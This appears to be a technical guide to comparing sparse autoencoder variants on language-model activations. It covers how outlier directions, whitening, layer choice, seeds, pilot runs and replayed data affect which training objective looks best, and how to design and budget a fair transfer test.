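In the trained SAEs, between 38 and 106 latents, about 1% of the live ones, together reconstruct PC1. At most 2.6% of these latents reappear when the SAE is retrained from another random start. They also use up the sparsity budget. On outlier tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents are at least slightly aligned with PC1.

Deleting one of these latents raises the model's loss a lot, so they look very important by that measure. In the example, deleting one of the two latents in the last row leaves (3, −4), which has a vertical error of 4 even though the original activation had no vertical part. Delisle and Tan tested whether such errors explain the higher loss by deleting only the part of each latent's contribution that lies outside PC1. That reproduced 88–100% of the damage in GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, and 71–78%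 in Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-6.9B.

### A ranking that depends on the model

Delisle and Tan compared how reproducible the most important latents are under five training objectives. For each SAE, they found the 50 latents whose deletion raised the loss most and checked how many had a counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random initialization. A counterpart is a latent whose dictionary direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. The table gives the average percentage of the top 50 latents that had a counterpart.

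| Model | PC1 share | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10.0 | 18.0 | 26.0 | 15.0 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87.0 | 96.5 |
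| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 95.0 |

TopK ranks last for reproducibility on all six non-Gemma models, but second on Gemma-2-2B and joint second on Gemma-2-9B. ReLU ranks first on every model except Llama, where Gated is slightly ahead. Testing only Gemma would make TopK look like one of the more reproducible designs, which it isn't on most of the other models.

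Some of the smaller gaps are unreliable. In a repeat with five random starts per model, TopK slightly led BatchTopK on Llama, 60.4% to 58.6%. The large gaps remained, such as 6.4% versus 32.3% on Qwen.

The Gated results are unstable. On Pythia-6.9B, raising the gate penalty from 7 to 8 increased sharing from 15% to 77%, which moved Gated from fourth place to second. One of the three Qwen runs failed. A likely reason for the instability is that the gate penalty doesn't act on the parameters that only set the latents' values. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty on the values in GPT-2 and let it update only those parameters, sharing rose from 11% to 89%.

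The training runs were also small. Each SAE trained on 5 million distinct tokens, compared with 500 million in SAEBench, and had only four times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. JumpReLU's thresholds followed a schedule instead of being learned by gradient descent, and the comparison did not include Matryoshka or P-anneal.

This ranking measures reproducibility, not quality. Two training runs can find the same poor dictionary, and ReLU comes last on most SAEBench metrics despite its near-perfect reproducibility. Removing PC1 before training also had little effect on scores similar to SAEBench's. Average accuracy on sparse probing with 20 latents changed by less than one point on every model, and automated interpretability scores for randomly chosen latents changed by about 0.03 at most.

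The 100 most important latents were much more sensitive to PC1. On Pythia-1.4B, their interpretability score rose from 0.55 to 0.73 when PC1 was absent from training. PC1 is therefore mainly a problem for people who select latents by importance, for example to trace how a model computes an answer. They can exclude latents aligned with PC1 from their ranking without retraining the SAE. When Delisle and Tan excluded latents whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 was at least 0.01, top-50 sharing rose to between 77.5% and 96%.

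### What happens when PC1 is removed

Two experiments test whether PC1 causes the low reproducibility. In one, Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and changed nothing else.

| Strength of added penalty | Top-50 sharing | L0 | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.0 | 0.139 |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 64.0 | 0.139 |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.8 | 0.139 |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.5 | 0.139 |

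The penalty made the top latents reproducible with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. The number of latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE, whereas the toy example suggests that one latent would take over PC1. Most of these partly aligned latents now recurred between runs. The penalty seems to make training settle on similar solutions, even when they use many latents.

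In the other experiment, they subtracted the PC1 component from every activation, trained the SAE on the remainder and added the component back to the SAE's output. They call this PC1 bypass. Across the models where important latents had been less reproducible than average, top-50 sharing for TopK rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Results for the Gemma models changed little.

Bypass also makes the reproducibility rankings of different models more alike. This comparison uses Delisle and Tan's results, though they don't make it themselves. The table shows Kendall's tau between each model's ranking of the five objectives and Gemma-2-2B's, with PC1 either present in both models or removed from both. It also shows ReLU's lead over TopK in percentage points.

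| Model | Tau with PC1 | Tau without PC1 | ReLU's lead with PC1 | ReLU's lead without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 94.5 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 0.6 | 41.0 | 13.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 87.0 | 6.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 88.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 91.0 | 1.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.4 | 1.0 | 87.5 | 11.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

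Removing PC1 improves agreement with Gemma-2-2B in all six models where PC1 holds more than 90% of the variance. It doesn't improve agreement in Gemma-2-9B, where PC1 matters least. The exact tau values are fragile, because without PC1 many of the objectives are only one or two points apart. The drop in ReLU's lead is more convincing. Removing PC1, one direction out of thousands, eliminates most of the apparently large difference between training objectives.

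Bypass also improved reconstruction, reducing TopK's content FVU by 34% on Qwen and by 1–5% on the other models. It adds one coefficient per token for PC1, but when Delisle and Tan lowered k to 63 to compensate, almost all of the gain on Qwen remained. On a model like Qwen, how an SAE handles PC1 could therefore matter more for reconstruction than the choice between BatchTopK and Matryoshka, whose errors differed by only about 7% on Gemma.

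### The effect of the first token, text length and layer

PC1's share depends heavily on which tokens one counts. Delisle and Tan recalculated it without the first position, and again without the first position or any special tokens, such as the marker some models place before a text.

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
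| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, excluding the first token almost eliminates the problem. Ignoring that position when ranking GPT-2's latents raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 70%, without retraining. In Pythia and Qwen, excluding the first token isn't enough, because massive activations also occur later in the text.

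Longer texts contain fewer opening tokens per thousand, which can lower PC1's share. For a publicly released Pythia-160M SAE, PC1's share was 88% on 128-token passages, 67% on 512-token passages and 33% on 2,049-token passages. Delisle and Tan's main experiments used passages of up to 128 tokens, while SAEBench trained on 1,024-token passages, so PC1 is probably less dominant in SAEBench's Pythia setting than their experiments suggest.

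The layer matters as well. In Pythia-160M, PC1 holds 10% of the variance after layer 0, about 93% after layers 3 to 5, 87% after layer 8 (the one SAEBench uses) and 45% after layer 10. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs at three depths:

| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | PC1 share | Top-50 sharing | Top-50 sharing with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 14% | 68% |
| 12 | 93% | 8% | 92% |
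| 23 (last) | 11% | 96% | 92% |

At the last layer, TopK's important latents are reproducible without correction. TopK might therefore rank much higher there than at layer 12, but Delisle and Tan didn't train the other variants at the last layer.

### How outliers distort comparisons between recipes

Some training recipes remove unusually large activations. This can reverse a comparison, depending on whether the evaluation removes them too. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan trained one TopK SAE on all tokens and another without the outliers:

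| Training data | Total FVU, all tokens | Total FVU, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.004 | 0.0944 |
| Without outliers | 3.533 | 0.0930 |

The filtered SAE is slightly better on ordinary tokens. Over all tokens combined, it does far worse than predicting the mean activation, because it never learned to reconstruct the outliers. Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Qwen models, has the same problem. One of its layer 7 SAEs has a total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 1.02 on all tokens, but 0.24 when the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations are excluded.

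Outliers may also explain why Ghosh and colleagues' Pythia SAEs had far more active latents than intended. The excess over the target L0 was much larger at a width of 65k than at 16k, but at 65k it was about the same for both targets. A few outlier tokens that each activated a large fraction of the dictionary would produce this pattern. The SAEs might then be about as sparse as intended on ordinary tokens. Comparing the median number of active latents with the mean would test this, since a few extreme tokens barely affect the median.

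### Whitening can narrow the gap between variants

Whitening goes further than removing PC1. It rotates the activations onto their principal components and rescales each component to have the same variance. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) trained ReLU and TopK SAEs with and without whitening in SAEBench's two settings, at two widths and several sparsity levels. The table gives the averages across both models.

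| Metric | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening improved probing accuracy by about 0.055 for both TopK and ReLU SAEs but worsened reconstruction. It also reduced TopK's lead over ReLU on SCR from 0.135 to 0.033, which is close to the noise threshold of about 0.03 for a single pair of SAEs. A preprocessing step can therefore remove most of a gap that would otherwise look like an architectural advantage.

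A difference in sparsity could explain part of this change. Whitening rescales the activations, which can shift ReLU's L0 but not TopK's. Sarawatula and Klindt kept the penalty settings the same and don't report the resulting L0. The probing gain is better supported because it also appears for TopK.

Whitening may also harm reconstruction less than the variance scores suggest. When Delisle and Tan whitened Qwen's activations, TopK's total FVU became 2.4 times as large, but its content FVU fell by 39% and the language model's loss with the SAE in place improved slightly. Choosing by total FVU would have meant picking the unwhitened recipe, which was the worse one. In Sarawatula and Klindt's experiments, however, loss recovered fell too, so whitening did harm reconstruction there.

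In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) compare BatchTopK and Matryoshka on whitened activations. They trained both on 50 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with five random starts each. At a width of 65k and a target L0 of 400, BatchTopK scored 0.770 on single-latent probing and Matryoshka scored 0.772. On RAVEL, BatchTopK scored 0.740 and Matryoshka scored 0.737.

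Whitening may not be why Matryoshka lacks its usual lead in Vafaii and colleagues' comparison. Matryoshka often has no advantage above an L0 of 200 in SAEBench either, and Vafaii and colleagues don't report the same comparison without whitening. Repeating the comparison at an L0 of 80, with and without whitening, would show whether Matryoshka's lead depends on whitening.

### What to measure in a new setting

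These checks need only the language model and a sample of its activations, so one can run them before training any SAEs. Delisle and Tan estimated PC1 from 50,000 activations. The sample should use the same passage length and token filtering as the planned SAE training.

| Check | Warning sign | What it warns of |
|---|---|---|
| PC1's share of the variance, with and without the first token and special tokens | A share above about 90% on the tokens used for training | Total FVU hides most of the content error, and importance rankings may select latents that won't recur. If the share drops without the first token, excluding that token may be enough. |
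| Length of each activation vector compared with the median | A small group of tokens more than about ten times the median | Results may depend on whether training and evaluation both filter outliers, and average L0 may be misleading. |
| The model's accuracy on the benchmark's concept tasks, and that of classifiers on its raw activations | Accuracy close to guessing | A low or reversed score may reflect weak concepts, as Karvonen and colleagues suspected for Pythia-160M, and not a worse variant. |

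A fixed cutoff for outliers can fail, so plotting the lengths of the activation vectors is safer. In Qwen3-8B, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length all removed the same 0.8% of tokens at layers 7 and 18, but at layer 30 the highest cutoff removed none.

Delisle and Tan's screening method is a useful example for tasks that require the model to give an answer. They used pairs of prompts with different correct answers and kept only the pairs where the model preferred the correct answer on both prompts. They also required at least 60% accuracy and 200 usable examples. Pythia-70M failed this screen on a task that requires identifying who receives something in a sentence, so they excluded it from that comparison.

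## Running a transfer test and choosing a variant

A transfer test is useful for choosing one variant to use across many layers, sites or models, or for checking a published claim that a variant is best. Someone who needs an SAE for only one setting can skip the test and train and compare the candidate variants in that setting.

### The procedure

Start with two to four variants and one primary metric. Each extra variant adds comparisons that can go wrong by chance. The metric should follow from what the SAE is for:

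| Intended use | Primary metric |
|---|---|
| Replacing activations with the SAE's output | increase in the model's loss |
| Detecting a labelled concept with one latent | sae-probes, one latent |
| Having a general latent fire whenever its concept applies | feature absorption |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | RAVEL, on Gemma models |
| Reading descriptions of latents | automated interpretability, with one pipeline for every SAE |
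| Steering the model's output | a direct steering test |

A transfer test should start with a check of the scoring code on a public SAE, before any training. Chanin compared nine scores for a 16k Gemma Scope SAE with SAEBench's published scores. Eight agreed to within 0.012, and SCR with 500 latents was 0.042 lower.

The next step is to choose settings that each differ from a reference setting in one factor. If the reference is the residual stream at a middle layer, the others could be the residual stream at an early and a late layer, and the MLP and attention outputs at the middle layer. Results from a second language model are harder to interpret because the vector length, the training data and the strength of the concepts all change at once. The reference should be a setting where someone has already reported that one architecture outperforms others, so that there is a lead to test for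 transfer.

Every variant should train on the same tokens in the same order, with the same batch size, token filtering and protection against dead latents. Some hyperparameters suit one variant better than another, so each variant should also get the same number of tuning runs. Karvonen and colleagues rescale the activations to a mean squared length of one before training, which helps the same hyperparameters work across layers and models.

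Unequal tuning can make a variant look better than the baseline when it isn't. Suppose tuning makes no real difference, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.009. The best of 20 runs will score about 0.017 above the average run. A researcher who tries 20 configurations of a new variant and one of the baseline will probably see a gain. Retraining the chosen configurations with new seeds removes this bias.

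Karvonen and colleagues recommend training at several L0 values between 20 and 200. Three targets, such as 40, 80 and 160, are enough to show whether the winner depends on sparsity. The comparison should use each SAE's measured L0, not its target. If one JumpReLU SAE scores 0.74 at an L0 of 70 and another scores 0.78 at 110, a straight line between them gives 0.75 at 80, which can be compared with the score of a BatchTopK SAE whose L0 is 80. Extending the line beyond the measured values is much riskier.

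Then repeat the training with at least three seeds and test the margin before looking at the order. Suppose two variants have these sae-probes scores:

| Site | Matryoshka | BatchTopK | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.776, 0.780, 0.784 | 0.765, 0.768, 0.771 | 0.012 |
| MLP output | 0.742, 0.746, 0.750 | 0.738, 0.744, 0.747 | 0.003 |

With three seeds per variant, a lead is reliable if it is at least 2.27 times s, the typical spread between seeds of the same variant. In the residual stream, s is 0.0035, so the threshold is 0.008 and the lead of 0.012 is reliable. At the MLP output, s is 0.0043, so the threshold is 0.010 and the lead of 0.003 is too small to be reliable.

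Matryoshka's lead was 0.009 smaller at the MLP output, but that change is too small to show that its advantage depends on the site. Each lead has a standard error of s × √(2/3), which gives 0.0029 and 0.0035. The standard error of the change is therefore √(0.0029² + 0.0035²) ≈ 0.0045. Multiplying this by 2.306, the t-distribution's value for eight degrees of freedom, gives a threshold of 0.010, slightly more than the observed change.

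Finally, the write-up should include every setting tested, even those where the favoured variant lost. If two variants are equally good and a researcher compares them in nine settings, there is a 20% chance that a particular one will beat the other at the 95% level in at least one setting. A paper that showed only that setting would look convincing even though the variants are equally good.

### What the runs cost

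Testing four variants at three L0 values, with three seeds, on three layers and three sites of one language model takes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 training runs. Chanin's 32k SAEs for Gemma-2-2B each took about three hours to train on 300 million tokens with an H100 GPU. At that rate, 324 runs would take about 970 GPU-hours, and a larger language model would need more.

Scoring adds 110 minutes per SAE for all eight metrics on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, according to SAEBench's timing table, or 594 hours for 324 SAEs. The paper's text gives 65 minutes, which matches the table's total if RAVEL is excluded. Scoring only reconstruction and sae-probes takes 10 to 30 minutes per SAE on Chanin's H100 once the activations are stored.

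Most of the full design is unnecessary. Each row below adds one cut to the row above it:

| Design | Runs | GPU-hours | What the cut gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 324 | 972 | nothing |
| Three layers of the residual stream, and the other two sites at the middle layer only | 180 | 540 | whether the effect of the site depends on the layer |
| One seed at the lowest and highest L0, three at the middle one | 100 | 300 | separate noise estimates at the outer L0 values |
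| Two variants | 50 | 150 | the rest of the ranking |
| The reference setting and one other | 20 | 60 | every other layer and site |

The 50-run design can still test whether one variant's lead over another holds when the layer or site changes. Four tuning runs for each variant in each of the design's five settings would add 40 runs, but these can be shorter than the main runs.

Cutting seeds at the middle L0 is a poor way to save compute. Going from three seeds to two raises the smallest reliable difference from 2.27 to 4.30 times the spread between seeds. With one seed, the spread can't be estimated, so there is no way to tell whether a changed order is real or due to the choice of seed.

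Comparing two variants in a single setting takes only ten runs, or about 30 GPU-hours. This is often less work than figuring out whether someone else's ranking applies.

### Whether short runs give the same order

Short pilot runs would save a lot of compute if they ranked the variants in the same order as full runs. Karvonen and colleagues scored 16k TopK and ReLU SAEs at several points in training and found that many metrics reach most of their final value by 50 million tokens. But two variants can still be in the wrong order when both are close to their final scores.

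Ghosh and colleagues report enough scores to check whether the order in the short run matches the order at 500 million tokens, although they don't make this comparison. Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU form three pairs in each of their ten combinations of model, width and target L0, or 30 pairs per metric. The table counts the pairs that kept the same order and those that reversed. The rest were ties.

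| Metric | 5M: same, opposite | 50M: same, opposite |
|---|---|---|
| SCR, 20 latents | 22, 8 | 27, 3 |
| Automated interpretability | 21, 9 | 26, 3 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 24, 5 | 25, 5 |
| Absorption score | 23, 6 | 19, 11 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 18, 12 | 15, 14 |
| Loss recovered (23 pairs) | 11, 7 | 13, 2 |

Seven pairs tie on loss recovered at 500 million tokens, which leaves 23 in that row. Each score comes from one training run, so some of the reversals are noise.

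For sparse probing, the order at 50 million tokens predicted the final order no better than chance, mainly because most of the final gaps were tiny. Ten pairs ended up more than 0.035 apart, which is Chanin's noise threshold, and eight of those were already in their final order at 50 million tokens. In the other two, the variants were within 0.003 of each other then. A pilot can therefore detect a large probing lead, but a small lead in a pilot doesn't indicate which variant will finish ahead.

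SCR kept its order surprisingly well. The winner at 50 million tokens was the final winner in all ten combinations, compared with six at 5 million. But the scores themselves changed enormously, as the 16k SAEs for Pythia-160M with a target L0 of 80 show:

| Training tokens | Matryoshka | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 0.136 | 0.189 | 0.240 |
| 25M | −0.040 | 0.183 | 0.246 |
| 50M | −0.302 | 0.027 | 0.208 |
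| 500M | −0.187 | −0.184 | 0.204 |

JumpReLU leads throughout, but its lead over BatchTopK grows from 0.051 to 0.388. After 5 million tokens, all three variants seem to remove some of the unwanted concept. By the end, switching off latents makes the classifier worse for two of the variants. Someone who stopped at 5 million tokens would have picked the best variant but greatly underestimated how much the choice matters.

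Absorption has the opposite problem, because a short pilot understates the advantage that people most want from Matryoshka. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65k latents and a target L0 of 80, Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK in absorption score was 0.026 at 5 million tokens, 0.091 at 50 million and 0.230 at 500 million. Most of that growth came from BatchTopK's score falling from 0.899 to 0.750. ReLU's score on Gemma also fell, by an average of 0.098 between 5 and 500 million tokens. Absorption seems to take time to develop, so a short run compares the variants before it has fully appeared.

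How well an early checkpoint predicts the final order also depends on the model. On Gemma, all 12 pairs compared on absorption were in their final order at 5 million tokens, and 11 were at 50 million. On Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M together, only 11 of 18 were in their final order at 5 million tokens, and 8 were at 50 million. Among the Qwen SAEs with a target L0 of 80, JumpReLU led on both absorption and SCR at 5 million tokens, but Matryoshka led on both at 500 million.

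Sparsity can also change during training. For Pythia's 65k SAEs with a target L0 of 80, BatchTopK's measured L0 fell from 352 with 5 million tokens to 268 with 500 million, while JumpReLU's rose from 297 to 322. BatchTopK was therefore denser than JumpReLU in the pilot but sparser at the end.

These rows may not be equivalent to ordinary short runs. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimization steps fixed, but also that they used each activation only once. At their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations last about 2,400 steps and 500 million last about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be true. If they reused activations, the rows show the effect of less varied data rather than less training.

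Pilots are still useful for finding the penalty that gives the right L0, revealing dead latents and checking whether a metric has room to distinguish SAEs. They can also justify dropping a variant that is far behind on reconstruction or automated interpretability, but they shouldn't settle a choice between variants with similar scores, or any choice based on absorption.

The pilot's activations should be a random sample. Ghosh and colleagues also tried selecting activations that were as far apart as possible. At 5 million tokens on Gemma, this raised the average activation length by 29%, and a 16k BatchTopK SAE with a target L0 of 80 ended up with an L0 of 51.

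### Reusing stored activations

Another way to reduce compute is to generate fewer activations and train on them repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) studies how many distinct activations an SAE needs when the total amount of training is fixed. An SAE can't learn a feature that never occurs in its data, however many times it trains on that data. If a feature occurs on one token in ten million and tokens are independent, the chance of missing it is about 61% in a sample of 5 million and 2% in a sample of 40 million.

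The researchers trained SAEs with 32k latents on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each SAE on 640 million activations in total, drawn from a stored set of 5 million to 640 million distinct activations. They then looked for the smallest set that gave an explained variance (1 minus FVU) within 0.005 of the best result.

| Variant | L0 | Best explained variance | Smallest sufficient set |
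|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.681 | 40 million |
| BatchTopK | 32 | 0.680 | 40 million |
| JumpReLU | about 100 | 0.763 | 40 million |

TopK and BatchTopK are tied here. JumpReLU scored higher, but it used about three times as many latents per token, so its score doesn't establish its rank, and Koriagin and colleagues don't rank it for that reason. They also trained only one SAE per configuration.

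All three variants needed the same amount of data, so using a shared set of 40 million activations in a transfer test probably doesn't favour any of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, that set takes about 305 GiB per layer and site, and it can be reused for every variant, L0 value and seed. Suppose generating an activation takes four times as much compute as one SAE training step on it. Training one SAE on 640 million fresh activations then takes 640 × (4 + 1) = 3,200 units of compute, while replaying 40 million activations 16 times takes 40 × 4 + 640 × 1 = 800, a quarter as much. Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure actual running times.

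Training on the same 40 million activations 16 times gives the SAE 640 million activations in total, unlike a single pass over 40 million tokens. The total matters separately from the number of distinct activations. With 128 million activations in total, the best explained variance for a 32k BatchTopK SAE was 0.661 instead of 0.680, a far bigger difference than the one between TopK and BatchTopK.

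Replay has limits for ranking variants:

- The tolerance of 0.005 is more than ten times the gap between TopK and BatchTopK (0.0004), so a set that is "sufficient" could still change the order of two close variants.
- Wider dictionaries need more data. At the same total, the smallest sufficient set was 20 million for 16k latents and 80 million for 64k. Mathematical text needed 80 million at a width of 32k.
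- Absorption in the 32k and 64k BatchTopK SAEs got worse as the set grew, although reconstruction had levelled off. A small set may therefore understate Matryoshka's advantage, just as a short run does.
- SAEs that share a stored set differ only in their random start and the order of their data. The spread between them leaves out the variation that comes from sampling different text.

Koriagin and colleagues found the same levelling off at layers 5 and 25 of Llama and in three Qwen3 models. They used only one variant in each of those tests, BatchTopK for Llama and TopK for Qwen, so they have shown that the three variants need the same amount of data for only one layer of one model.

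### Signs that a comparison has failed

Most failed comparisons leave visible traces, and it pays to look for them before interpreting a changed ranking.

| Problem | Visible sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched L0 | Measured L0 differs by more than about 10%, or the mean is far above the median | Interpolate to a common L0, or retrain |
| Undertuned baseline | The baseline scores below published results for the same setting, or its best hyperparameter is the most extreme one tried | Widen the search and give both variants equal trials |
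| Dead latents | Far more latents never fire in one variant than in the other | Add the auxiliary loss or change the initialization for both |
| Metric at its floor | Trained SAEs score about the same as a random one | Choose another metric or setting |
| Metric at its ceiling | Every SAE gets nearly the maximum score | Use harder tasks or fewer latents |
| Seed-driven winner | Different seeds have different winners | Report a tie, or train more seeds |

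Dead latents are worth checking for even when variants nominally share a training recipe. Karvonen and colleagues found that initializing the decoder as the transpose of the encoder was important for avoiding them, so a variant whose code omits this step starts at a disadvantage.

The floor is often higher than expected. Chanin built an SAE with random weights and the same L0 as a trained Gemma Scope SAE. With five latents, the random SAE scored 0.745 on sae-probes, compared with 0.881 for the trained one. On automated interpretability, it scored 0.694, compared with 0.790. A variant with 75% accuracy on sae-probes in this setting has therefore learned almost nothing useful for the task. Scoring one random SAE per setting takes little compute and is enough to find the floor.

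RAVEL scores on Pythia-160M are an example of a floor. Ghosh and colleagues report these scores even though SAEBench doesn't support the test on Pythia. They all lie between 0.481 and 0.502, across every variant, width, L0 and amount of data. An intervention with no effect would score about the same, so any ranking of these SAEs on RAVEL would be meaningless.

A metric is just as uninformative when nearly every SAE scores close to the maximum. On artificial activations, nearly all of Chanin's trained SAEs reached more than 99% accuracy when a classifier could use 16 latents to detect a single feature, even though their dictionaries' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

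### Choosing without a test

Someone who can't train several SAEs should first look for a public one for the same model, layer and site. If its L0 is between about 20 and 200 and it reconstructs the user's own text well, using it is usually better than training a new one. Differences between training recipes can be larger than differences between variants, so a carefully trained JumpReLU SAE may well beat a hastily trained Matryoshka one. Other researchers' findings about a public SAE's latents also apply directly, which they wouldn't for a new SAE.

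There are three good reasons to train a new SAE anyway:

- The public SAE fails on the tokens that matter, for instance because its training left out the outlier tokens that the application includes.
- It reads a different vector, such as the attention output before the final linear map when the application needs the output after it.
- The application depends on general latents without holes, and the only public SAE is a wide, sparse one of a variant prone to absorption.

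The choice of variant for a new SAE depends mostly on its intended use. If reconstruction matters most, BatchTopK is a sensible default at any site because it consistently outperforms ReLU. JumpReLU is about as good, but its L0 is harder to control. Plain TopK is also fine if it is trained with the auxiliary loss.

If general concepts matter most, Matryoshka is worth using despite its slightly worse reconstruction in the residual stream, at least for a 65k dictionary with an L0 near 80. With 16k latents and an L0 of 160, its absorption advantage over BatchTopK is negligible, so BatchTopK, the simpler design, is good enough. For detecting a known concept, a classifier trained on the raw activations is the first thing to try, and no variant has a reliable enough lead to justify switching.

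Several other rankings should count as unknown, including the order of TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated when their scores are close, Matryoshka's lead at MLP and attention outputs, and its SCR lead on unmeasured models. In those cases, it is reasonable to choose the variant with the best-tested code and the fewest settings to tune, and to use the time saved to check the SAE's L0, dead latents and reconstruction.
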